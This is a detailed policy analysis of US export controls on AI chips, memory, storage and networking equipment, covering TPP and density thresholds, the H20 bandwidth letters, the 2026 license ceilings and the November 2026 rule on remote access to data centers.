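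Slower links were a disadvantage, but engineers could work around much of it. They can divide a model so that its parts exchange less data, or schedule transfers while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used both methods to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. That report came too late to influence the 2023 revision, but it supports BIS's decision to stop treating a cut in link speed as sufficient.

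### Why BIS replaced interconnect with density

In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition. A TPP of 4,800 was then enough by itself to subject a chip to controls, and the A800 and H800 became controlled. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS presented the new rules as closing loopholes in the old ones.

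Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b contains a transfer rate in the revised entry, but BIS's explanation suggests otherwise. When a commenter asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the old measure of interconnect, BIS mistakenly replied that it was retaining this parameter. An exporter has to follow the entry itself, because an agency's reply to a comment can't add a condition that the regulation lacks. An exporter who relied on the reply might have concluded that an H800 was still uncontrolled.

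Removing the interconnect condition left another possible workaround. If the only threshold were 4,800 TPP, a manufacturer could sell smaller chips that each fell below it, and a buyer could combine enough of them to match a restricted chip. The density test is meant to prevent this, because dividing a large chip into smaller ones reduces the performance of each but leaves performance per square millimeter the same.

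If Nvidia split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimeters, so its density would still be about 6 and it would fall under a.2. A real example is Nvidia's L4, a small data center accelerator. Its TPP of 1,936 is well below 4,800, but its die is only about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.6. Eight or nine L4s together have about the same TPP as one H100.

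The test stops working if a chip is split into small enough pieces. An A100 split into four would give chips of 1,248 TPP each, below the 1,600 minimum, and no density would bring them under 3A090. BIS has to set a minimum, or the entry would cover small, efficient chips that do minor jobs in a data center. The minimum leaves the workaround open but makes it less attractive, because a buyer who uses very small chips has to pay for more packages, boards and cables, and move more data over slow connections.

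### The H20

Nvidia designed its next products for China around the new figures. The H20 uses the same kind of die as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

The H20 was therefore far below both tests for 3A090.a. It fell outside b.1 because its TPP was 32 points, or just over 1 percent, short of 2,400. Another 2 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have brought it to the threshold. It fell outside b.2, which starts at 1,600 TPP, because its density was below 3.2. It needed a large die to stay under that limit. On a die of 700 square millimeters, the same performance would have given a density of 3.4 and made the H20 a 3A090.b chip.

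Nvidia prepared two smaller chips at about the same time, each below a different threshold. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.1, again just under 3.2. The L2, a slower relative of the L4, has a density of more than 5, but its TPP of about 1,544 is below the minimum.

The H20 also shows why it could matter that "processing unit" is undefined. Its general circuits can perform about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 1,408 TPP. If BIS required exporters to add this to the tensor cores' 2,368, the total would be 3,776 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. Nvidia sold the H20 as an uncontrolled product, so it evidently did not add the two figures.

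The 2023 thresholds did force Nvidia to give up most of what BIS had chosen to measure in order to stay outside the entry. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, while the A800 kept all of the A100's. Whether that reduction was enough depends on how well TPP represents a chip's value for AI.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures peak arithmetic speed, which no accelerator sustains for long. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on as many as 16,000 H100s, it reported using about 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Software accounts for much of the difference between chips. A new company's accelerator may have the same TPP as an Nvidia product but do much less useful work, because programmers have had less time to tune their code for it. In that case, the threshold restricts a chip that is less useful than it appears.

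Peak performance overstates what a chip can do, but two exporters with the same data sheet will get the same answer. If the threshold used measured speed instead, the result would depend on the model, the test program and the software version. A chip might then be uncontrolled when a company shipped it and controlled after a software update three months later.

Sparsity can cause an error in the other direction. A chip rated at 299 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,784, just under the main threshold. If it can skip half the multiplications, it can process a suitable model at the speed of a chip with twice that TPP. It gains this speed only if the developer has set enough of the model's values to zero, often in a fixed pattern, without making the model much worse. Since many developers do not do this, BIS's decision to count dense operations is reasonable. However,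 the rule is written for chips that handle both dense and sparse data, and the entry does not explain how to rate a chip built only for sparse data.

Low-precision formats are harder to handle because a 4-bit operation counts only a quarter as much toward TPP as a 16-bit one. A chip that performs 1,199 trillion 4-bit operations per second and one that performs 299 trillion 16-bit operations per second both have a TPP of just under 4,800. If a model works almost as well with 4-bit numbers, the first chip can do about four times as many useful operations. Developers already run many models at 4 or 8 bits, though training generally needs more precision for at least some of the work.

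Multiplying by bit length is still better than ignoring it. If BIS counted operations alone, a manufacturer could raise a chip's score several times over by switching to shorter numbers, and the rule would cover modest chips that use them. But the weighting assumes that precision and speed are interchangeable at a fixed rate, which becomes less accurate as developers learn to use shorter formats. In some experimental models, most values can only be −1, 0 or 1. A chip for these models could add and subtract instead of multiplying, and its maker might argue that it performs no multiply-accumulate computations.

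Splitting a processor into chiplets, small dies combined in one package, does not by itself keep it below the threshold. The list treats a package of several dies as one integrated circuit, so their TPPs are added together. The MI325X, which combines eight dies of about 2,600 TPP each, therefore counts as a single chip of 20,912 TPP.

The result depends on how the dies are packaged. Two H20s on a board are two uncontrolled chips. If Nvidia put the same two dies in one package, the TPP would be 4,736 and the density would remain 2.9, which would place the product in 3A090.b. Dies in a single package can usually communicate faster, so there is some reason to treat the two cases differently, but that reason weakens as connections between packages improve.

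TPP also doesn't depend on how many chips a customer buys, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. When a commenter saw a conflict with adjusted peak performance, BIS answered that this older measure adds up the performance of several chips, while 3A090 uses the performance of one.

The most important omission for the H20 is memory. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and for some AI work the fetching takes longer than the multiplying. A model with 70 billion weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, takes up 70 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits. To write a reply for one user, the chip reads essentially all of the weights for every token, which is a word or part of a word. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough for at most 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads about 4,000, enough for at most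 57.

The H20's arithmetic circuits could handle more than 2,000 tokens per second in this example, so they are idle most of the time. Their low speed hardly matters, and the H20 answers a single user slightly faster than the H100 despite having 15 percent of its TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each weight it reads can be used in many calculations, and it is far better for training. TPP is therefore a much better guide to how quickly a chip can train a model than to how quickly it can answer a single user.

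Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it is outside 3A090 too. The H20's TPP is only 18 percent higher, but its memory is more than four times as fast and holds at least three times as much. The US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 because of the chip's bandwidth.

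## Memory and storage

When a chip serves a single user, its memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can generate text, as in the H20 example. Nvidia's H200, which combines the H100's processor with faster memory, reads 4,800 gigabytes per second. Running the same 70-gigabyte model, it can generate at most 4,800 ÷ 70, or about 69, tokens per second.

Users served at the same time can share the weights, but not the data that each user's conversation adds as it grows. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back to produce each new one. In a model built like the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these results take up about 33 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. The H200 must then read 103 gigabytes per token, which lowers its limit to about 47 tokens per second. A second user with a conversation of the same length adds another 33 gigabytes.

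Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows more than 120-fold in a decade, while memory size and bandwidth grow only about 8-fold. A bandwidth threshold should therefore go out of date more slowly than a TPP threshold.

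### High-bandwidth memory as a product

BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in December 2024, when it added paragraph 3A090.c. The paragraph covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This density is the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by the area it occupies.

A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024 data connections that each carry 6.4 billion bits per second, or 819 gigabytes per second in total. It occupies roughly 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The older HBM2 reaches about 2.8, with 256 gigabytes per second and 92 square millimeters. A typical GDDR6 chip, the memory on many gaming cards, reaches about 0.4. The threshold falls in the wide gap between GDDR6 and HBM, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production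 exceeded it.

BIS tested density because manufacturers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by switching to more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The density test also covers custom designs that depart from the industry's official HBM standards. The method may still have a gap, because the exporter uses the area of the package if a stack is inside one, and an HBM3 stack in a package larger than about 410 square millimeters would fall below the threshold. Such a product would be unusual, but a drafter could close this gap by always using the area of the stack.

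Most HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. According to the law firm Covington, BIS can regulate Korean stacks made with American technology because it added 3A090.c to the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Covington also describes a license exception for stacks with a density below 3.3 that go directly to a packaging site. Among other conditions, the shipper must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country and cannot have a Chinese parent. HBM2, with a density of 2.8, could qualify, but HBM3 could not.

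3A090.c no longer applies to HBM once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, if the combined chip's main function is processing. The exporter instead classifies the whole chip by its TPP and performance density. BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished product would be sufficient. The logic chip that normally sits under an HBM stack and controls it does not count as a processor for this purpose.

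The H20 contains 96 gigabytes of HBM3, but its TPP is too low for 3A090. In early 2025 Nvidia could sell the complete chip to China without a license, although each of its memory stacks would have needed one if sold separately. BIS controlled separate stacks under 3A090.c to stop Chinese companies from buying HBM for their own accelerators, and an H20 does not help with that unless someone removes its memory. But it does give the buyer fast memory for running models, which 3A090.c was not written to prevent.

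### Advanced DRAM and the factories that make it

HBM is a form of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), which most computers use as their working memory. BIS has a separate definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses mainly to restrict equipment for factories in China. Until December 2024, that definition covered DRAM made with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines on a chip) of 18 nanometers or less.

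A factory could fit more memory in the same area without making those lines any finer, either by arranging the memory cells more compactly or by stacking chips. BIS therefore replaced half-pitch with two tests, either of which was sufficient: a cell area of less than 0.0019 square micrometers, or a memory density of more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

The first figure is close to the old limit. A cell in the usual DRAM layout has an area of six times the half-pitch squared, which is 0.00194 square micrometers (6 × 0.018²) at 18 nanometers. A more compact layout, with a cell area of four times the half-pitch squared, would meet the new test at just under 22 nanometers, which the old definition would not have covered.

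The second test deals with stacking. A 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack holds 128 gigabits on about 110 square millimeters, so its density is about 1.16 gigabits per square millimeter, four times the threshold. However, BIS's explanation of the accompanying note measures capacity in gigabytes, which would give the same stack a density of only 0.145 and put it outside the definition. BIS said its aim was to block future workarounds, especially for producing HBM, so gigabits must be the intended unit. BIS amended the December rule a month later, so these figures need checking against the current text before reuse.

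### The H20 letters

BIS can also require a license by sending a company an "is informed" letter. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

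BIS did not publish the limits. According to press reports, Intel told Chinese customers that a chip needed a license if its total DRAM bandwidth was at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its interconnect bandwidth was at least 1,100, or the two added up to at least 1,700. The limit on the sum stops manufacturers from avoiding the license requirement by keeping both figures just under their separate limits.

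The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. Its interconnect bandwidth is 1,028 GB/s, of which 900 comes from its links to other accelerators and 128 from its connection to the rest of the server. It therefore met the first and third conditions but not the second. The conditions distinguished it from the much older V100, which has a similar TPP but met none of them because its memory and interconnect bandwidth add up to only about 1,230 GB/s.

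Nvidia soon had a new product for China, the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its reported memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the limit of 1,400.

The government can issue a letter much faster than a rule, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. A distributor that got no letter had no published definition to apply, and a startup could have designed a chip above the limits without knowing they existed. In July 2025 the government said it would approve H20 sales, though Nvidia still needed a license for them.

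Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes a bill from Representative Brian Mast that would require the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any processor at least as capable as the H20. Such a definition needs to state which capabilities count. The A100 has twice the H20's TPP but only about half its memory bandwidth, so either chip could be considered more capable.

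### The January 2026 ceilings

The rule of January 15, 2026, defines total DRAM bandwidth to include all traffic between a processor and its DRAM, whether that DRAM is HBM in the same package or separate graphics memory. If the processor reaches some memory through a link to another device, the exporter can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but has to include it in one figure or the other. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid counting bandwidth by moving memory off the package.

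To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for one user and a 70-gigabyte model.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both ceilings | Maximum tokens per second |
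|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes | 86 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 114 |
| Half of a Blackwell Ultra (hypothetical) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No | 57 |

BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is at about three-quarters of each ceiling. The MI325X is only 88 points below the TPP ceiling of 21,000, which suggests that BIS chose that number to include it. The B200 exceeds the TPP ceiling by 71 percent but the bandwidth ceiling by only 23 percent. The last row shows why the TPP ceiling is still necessary, since a manufacturer could halve a newer chip's memory bandwidth and the chip would still have nearly twice the H200's TPP.

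Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap in memory bandwidth was never that large. The B200 has twice the bandwidth of the H20 and about 1.7 times that of the H200. The chips that China can apply to buy are therefore much closer to the B200 in performance when serving a single user than they are in TPP.

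The bandwidth ceiling also does not cover memory other than DRAM. Groq's first chip, which has a TPP of about 6,000, stores weights in memory on the processor itself and reads them at about 80,000 gigabytes per second. Because it uses no DRAM, its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. Its memory holds only 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needs about 300 of these chips. Such a design is expensive, but its high memory bandwidth lets it generate text very quickly.

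BIS attached several conditions that have little to do with a chip's speed. The product must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to American customers. The applicant must also show that exports will not delay American orders, describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorized remote use, and have an independent laboratory check the specifications. Only exports from the United States qualify, so a chip made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, which triggers the 25 percent tariff.

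### Approvals and deliveries

BIS approved large sales under the policy, but few chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). China was also restricting imports. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that Beijing allowed the first limited deliveries in August. Each buyer had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

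The scale of the approvals became public in November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) adds that all four Chinese companies highlighted by the committee, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. The January rule excludes military end users as the EAR defines them, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still be eligible. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

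By then the trade had stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had stopped shipping them by mid-November without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under American rules those chips were already in China. The low number of these chips in mainland data centers mostly reflects Chinese import policy, so it is poor evidence that the American ceilings are strict.

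### Drives

No current entry appears to require a license to export ordinary hard drives, solid-state drives or storage arrays to China because of their capacity or speed. The advanced computing entries don't cover them, and neither does the November 2026 rule on remote computing. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers only advanced chips other than HBM, computers that contain those chips, and related items.

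Two older entries come closer. Entry 3A002 covers some recorders that write to a disk or solid-state drive faster than 6.4 gigabits per second, but only if they also process radio signals while recording. Many laptop drives are faster than that, so the entry's scope depends mostly on the second condition. Earlier versions of 4A994, a computer entry, listed disk drives with transfer rates above about 3 megabytes per second, but that entry has only anti-terrorism controls, which do not normally require a license for China.

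The government usually restricts drives based on who is buying them or how they will be used. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than 7.4 million hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licenses. The drives were ordinary products, but Seagate needed licenses because of special restrictions on Huawei. A drive for a large supercomputer in China can also need a license, whatever the drive's specifications. Other drives fall under encryption entries or, for Russia, under rules based on tariff codes. BIS also restricts equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced flash memory, the storage chips in solid-state drives, but those restrictions don't cover sales of finished drives to China.

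Supporters of a storage threshold could point out that Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make nearly all the world's hard drives, which gives the United States and Japan considerable leverage. Storage is also becoming more useful for running models. DeepSeek saves intermediate results from processing earlier text on drives so that its accelerators do not have to recalculate them. This could let a company with few accelerators get more work out of them.

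AI training can use fairly ordinary drives. The roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 take up about 60 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a single large solid-state drive. Saving copies of a model during training is more demanding. Each copy of a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training. Saving it in one minute requires about 230 gigabytes per second, which 35 drives could provide at about 7 gigabytes per second each. A cluster large enough to train the model would normally have far more drives.

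Buyers can get around a limit on individual drives by using more of them. This works better with drives than with slower chips because software can easily split a file across many drives. Speed does not distinguish AI equipment from consumer products, since the fastest gaming drives read about as quickly as many data center models. Capacity would distinguish the two better, but a capacity limit would also cover drives for hospitals, banks and video archives. Buyers of solid-state drives could also turn to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese maker of flash memory.

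The argument for controlling flash is stronger when it works as a processor's memory. Sandisk and SK Hynix are developing "high-bandwidth flash", which stacks flash chips in a similar way to HBM and is meant to supply weights directly to an accelerator. Its traffic would not count toward total DRAM bandwidth, and it is unclear whether 3A090.c would cover it, because BIS's note to that paragraph refers to DRAM. A drafter could remove the doubt by applying the density test to any stacked memory designed to connect directly to a processor, whatever its type of memory cell.

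## Networking equipment and networked clusters

A network lets thousands of accelerators train the same model. Commonly, each accelerator or group of accelerators has its own copy of the model and processes a different portion of the training data. After every step, each copy has its own proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, which the accelerators must average before continuing.

For a model with 70 billion weights, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In a standard method of averaging gradients across accelerators, each accelerator sends about twice that amount, or 280 gigabytes, per step. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other accelerators in its server (the usual figure of 900 counts both directions), so the exchange takes about 0.6 seconds. A typical network card for connecting servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second each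 way, so the same exchange would take 5.6 seconds.

Engineers avoid most of that delay by doing part of the averaging inside each server. The eight accelerators first combine their gradients over the fast links. Each then exchanges only an eighth of the result with other servers, which cuts the data it sends over the slower network from 280 gigabytes to 35 and the transfer time to 0.7 seconds. Engineers can also split the arithmetic of one layer among several accelerators. Those accelerators must exchange data many times per step, so they usually have to be in the same server.

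Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections run through the circuit board and a few switch chips. Between servers, data passes through network cards, cables and separate switches. Over more than a few meters, the cable is usually optical fiber, with an optical module at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink beyond a single server to connect 72 accelerators across a whole rack, with the switches in their own trays.

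### A switch, a network card and an optical module on the list

An exporter might have to classify a switch with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second, a 400-gigabit network card and an 800-gigabit optical module. Paragraph 4A003.g, in the computer category, is the closest thing the Commerce Control List has to an entry for AI networking. It covers equipment specially designed to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second per link. A product that fits this description needs a license for export to China.

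The speed test excludes very little modern equipment. A single port on the example switch carries 100 gigabytes per second, 50 times the limit, so the classification depends on what the maker designed the switch to do. An Ethernet switch also carries web traffic and backups, and its maker can reasonably call it a general-purpose product. An NVLink switch has hardly any purpose except joining accelerators. But 4A003.g excludes internal connections, and a switch tray inside a rack that Nvidia sells as one computer is arguably internal. A similar switch in a separate cabinet, connecting several racks, would fit 4A003.g much better.

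4A003.g excludes passive equipment, such as plain copper cables, and "network access controllers", the EAR's term for the interface between a machine and a shared network. Most network cards are therefore outside 4A003.g at any speed. The lightly controlled entry 4A994 has a similar paragraph with the same exclusions and a much lower speed threshold.

Several of Nvidia's switches add up gradients as the data passes through, which saves the accelerators some work and raises the question of whether 3A090 covers the switches. Addition alone is not a multiply-accumulate computation, so it should not count toward TPP. Even if BIS counted it, the switch chip in an H100 server would have a TPP of only about 13, because it performs about 0.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

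The telecommunications entries are no more specific to AI. The stricter entry, 5A001, covers items such as radiation-hardened equipment, certain radios, phone interception devices and internet surveillance systems. Ordinary network equipment usually falls under 5A991, which has only anti-terrorism controls. Its thresholds date from when the internet was much slower. The threshold for equipment containing a network access controller is 33 megabits per second, and the example card is about 12,000 times faster.

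Optical modules can meet more than one test in 5A991. One test covers laser equipment with a wavelength above 1,000 nanometers, which generally includes longer-range modules (about 1,310 nanometers) but not short-range ones (about 850). Fast short-range modules still meet another test, for digital equipment above 45 megabits per second, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

Encryption can move the switch or the card to a stricter entry. In general, 5A002 covers products that keep data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, and it specifically lists networking equipment. A switch that encrypts the traffic on its ports with MACsec, a common standard that uses 128-bit or 256-bit keys, meets this test. A switch that encrypts only its administrator's login session can qualify for an exclusion, so two switches of the same speed in the same AI cluster can have different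 classifications.

Entry 5A992 covers mass-market encryption products, such as home routers, and is subject only to anti-terrorism controls. To qualify, a product must be on general sale, the buyer must be able to install it without much help from the supplier, and the encryption must be hard for the buyer to change. A large data center switch is less likely to qualify than a network card. Even so, a license exception for encryption products allows many sales of 5A002 equipment to private companies in China, if the exporter meets classification and reporting conditions.

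An AI server that encrypts its data can fall under the .z paragraphs of these entries, but an encrypting switch without an advanced chip does not.

| Product | Likely entry | What decides the classification | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch | 5A991, or 5A002 if it encrypts traffic | General function and encryption | None |
| External NVLink switch | Possibly 4A003.g | Special design for combining computers | Some, but scientific clusters meet the same test |
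| Network card | 5A991, or 5A002 or 5A992 if it encrypts traffic | Data rate and encryption | None |
| Optical module | 5A991 | Data rate and wavelength | None |

### Whether to control AI networking equipment

The best argument for a dedicated networking control is that it could make non-American accelerators harder to combine. US chip thresholds do not apply when a Chinese company buys Huawei accelerators. A Chinese company that cannot buy the fastest American chips can use a larger number of slower Chinese ones, but it then needs more networking equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, connects 384 Ascend accelerators using about 6,900 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator. The United States would have some leverage because Broadcom and Nvidia make many of the world's fastest switch chips.

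BIS has set limits on connection speed before, in the 2022 chip test and in the H20 letters. Those limits applied to the chip, not to the equipment that connects it to other chips.

The main objection to export limits based on a switch's total capacity is that they would affect a lot of trade that has nothing to do with AI. AI companies use much the same network equipment as everyone else. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet with commercially available switches, and cloud companies use similar ones to run websites and databases.

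Buyers could also work around such a limit by using more switches. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second can provide 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second each. In a standard two-layer network, 192 of these switches can connect 8,192 accelerators at full speed. If a rule restricted buyers to switches with half the capacity, they could connect the same number of accelerators by adding a third layer and using 640 switches. The larger network would cost more, consume more power and add some delay, but each accelerator could still send data at 400 gigabits per second.

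Optical modules are an even less promising target. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers and supply American data centers, so blocking sales of finished modules to China would achieve little. The lasers and signal-processing chips inside them may be a better target, since American and Japanese companies make many of the fastest ones. Controlling those parts would also affect modules that Chinese factories make for American buyers.

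A narrower rule could cover switches and switch chips designed or marketed to connect accelerators, if they give any one accelerator more than 400 gigabytes per second in each direction. The NVLink switches in an H100 server would exceed that limit, while a single 800-gigabit Ethernet port would be far below it. The rule would exclude most ordinary equipment, at least at first. But several ports can serve one accelerator, and Broadcom and other companies are adapting Ethernet for fast connections inside a rack, so BIS would probably have to revise the limit every few years.

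Such a rule would add little to the restrictions on complete Nvidia systems, because entries for advanced computers already cover them. It would mainly affect companies that build clusters from Chinese accelerators, so its value depends on how quickly those companies could replace American switch chips with Chinese ones.

### Defining the cluster instead

A rule can instead define the system that the parts form. The EAR's definition of a "supercomputer" requires at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of 400 racks each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. An ordinary switch that would not need a license for an office in China can need one if the exporter knows it will go into a supercomputer there.

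An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so 1,493 of them reach 100 petaflops. At 32 per rack, they fill 47 racks. The H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second but 44 trillion 32-bit ones, so 4,546 H20s reach 200 petaflops at 32 bits. Before the H20 letters, 3A090 did not require a license to sell the chip to a Chinese company, but the supplier could still need one if it knew the chips would go into a cluster of that size.

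These measures suit scientific computing better than AI. Nvidia sharply reduced the 64-bit speed of its Blackwell Ultra chip to about 1.3 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 77,000 of them to meet the 64-bit test. The 32-bit test still works, since about 2,500 of the chips would meet it. But AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and a manufacturer could also cut 32-bit speed without removing much that AI customers want.

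The volume limit can also exclude a cluster split between distant buildings. Two buildings with 1,200 H100s each have about 80 petaflops apiece, below both thresholds. If they are far enough apart, they do not form a supercomputer under this definition, even if a fast fiber connection lets them train one model. This arrangement is realistic, since Google used several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023.

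The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues defines a cluster more broadly. Its threshold of 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP, applies to chips that are in the same location, work together over a network, or sit in servers with a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second between them. The example network card is 16 times as fast as that, so almost any professional connection would meet the bandwidth condition. Moving half the chips to another city would not avoid the threshold if they all still worked together.

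BIS took a much looser approach in the Data Center Validated End-User program, created in 2024, which lets data centers abroad that it has approved in advance receive hardware without a separate license for each shipment. The program originally covered controlled items "necessary for a data center", which can include servers, switches and storage equipment. The phrase has no technical threshold, so people could disagree about whether it covers a spare network card.

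That vagueness is tolerable because the program permits exports. BIS reviews the data center and the requested items before approving them, and a seller who is unsure about a particular product can apply for an ordinary license. The same wording would work poorly in a prohibition, because transformers, chillers and fire doors are all necessary for a data center, and an exporter would have to guess which of them BIS meant.

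### Remote computing before November 2026

These definitions don't determine whether a Chinese company may rent a cluster in another country. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, data centers could therefore provide remote access to customers in countries where the hardware could not be exported without a license.

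Export controls have treated an export as the movement of an item or the release of technology. When a company in Beijing rents accelerators in Tokyo, the hardware stays in Tokyo and the company receives only the results. A supplier might therefore need a license to sell the company those accelerators but not to rent it time on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with new section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule was meant to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce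 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an end to loopholes that China had used for years.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new section still regulates hardware. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the items include 3A090 processors, 4A090 computers, related .z items, and the associated software and technology. They do not include ordinary switches.

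The requirement can also apply long after the original sale. Suppose a Japanese operator buys accelerators for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. Although the hardware has not moved, the EAR treat the change in its use as an in-country transfer. The operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case.

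The rule applies only to an export, reexport or transfer abroad, so it does not appear to prevent an American data center from renting chips to a Chinese company if the chips stay in the United States. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located" in its explanation, but it also says the control is meant to restrict overseas ones.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data center can provide at most 758 H100s without exceeding the limit of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3).

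| Chip | TPP | Largest number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 |

The limit is stricter for some newer chips when they train models at 16 bits. Blackwell Ultra's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the chip performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, so 200 Blackwell Ultras have only about two-thirds of the combined speed of 758 H100s.

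TPP is a rate, so the limit does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800-hours to train its V3 model. With 758 chips of the same speed, it would have needed about 153 days instead of the 57 days it took on its cluster of 2,048. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3 model, which would take more than four and a half years on 758 H100s. The limit would therefore seriously hinder training the largest models in one data center, but a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 there.

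### Counting linked data centers

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that operate as one system by pooling resources, sharing work and copying data. The connection can be digital, but a fast cable alone may not be enough to make sites "linked", since the description depends on how they work together.

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s near Tokyo and another 400 near Osaka. The first site provides 7,912,000 TPP and the second 6,329,600, so neither exceeds the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined 14,241,600 TPP exceeds it and the hardware needs a license. To keep the customer at both sites, the operator would have to get a license, reduce the rental by at least 142 chips, or separate the sites enough that they no longer count as linked.

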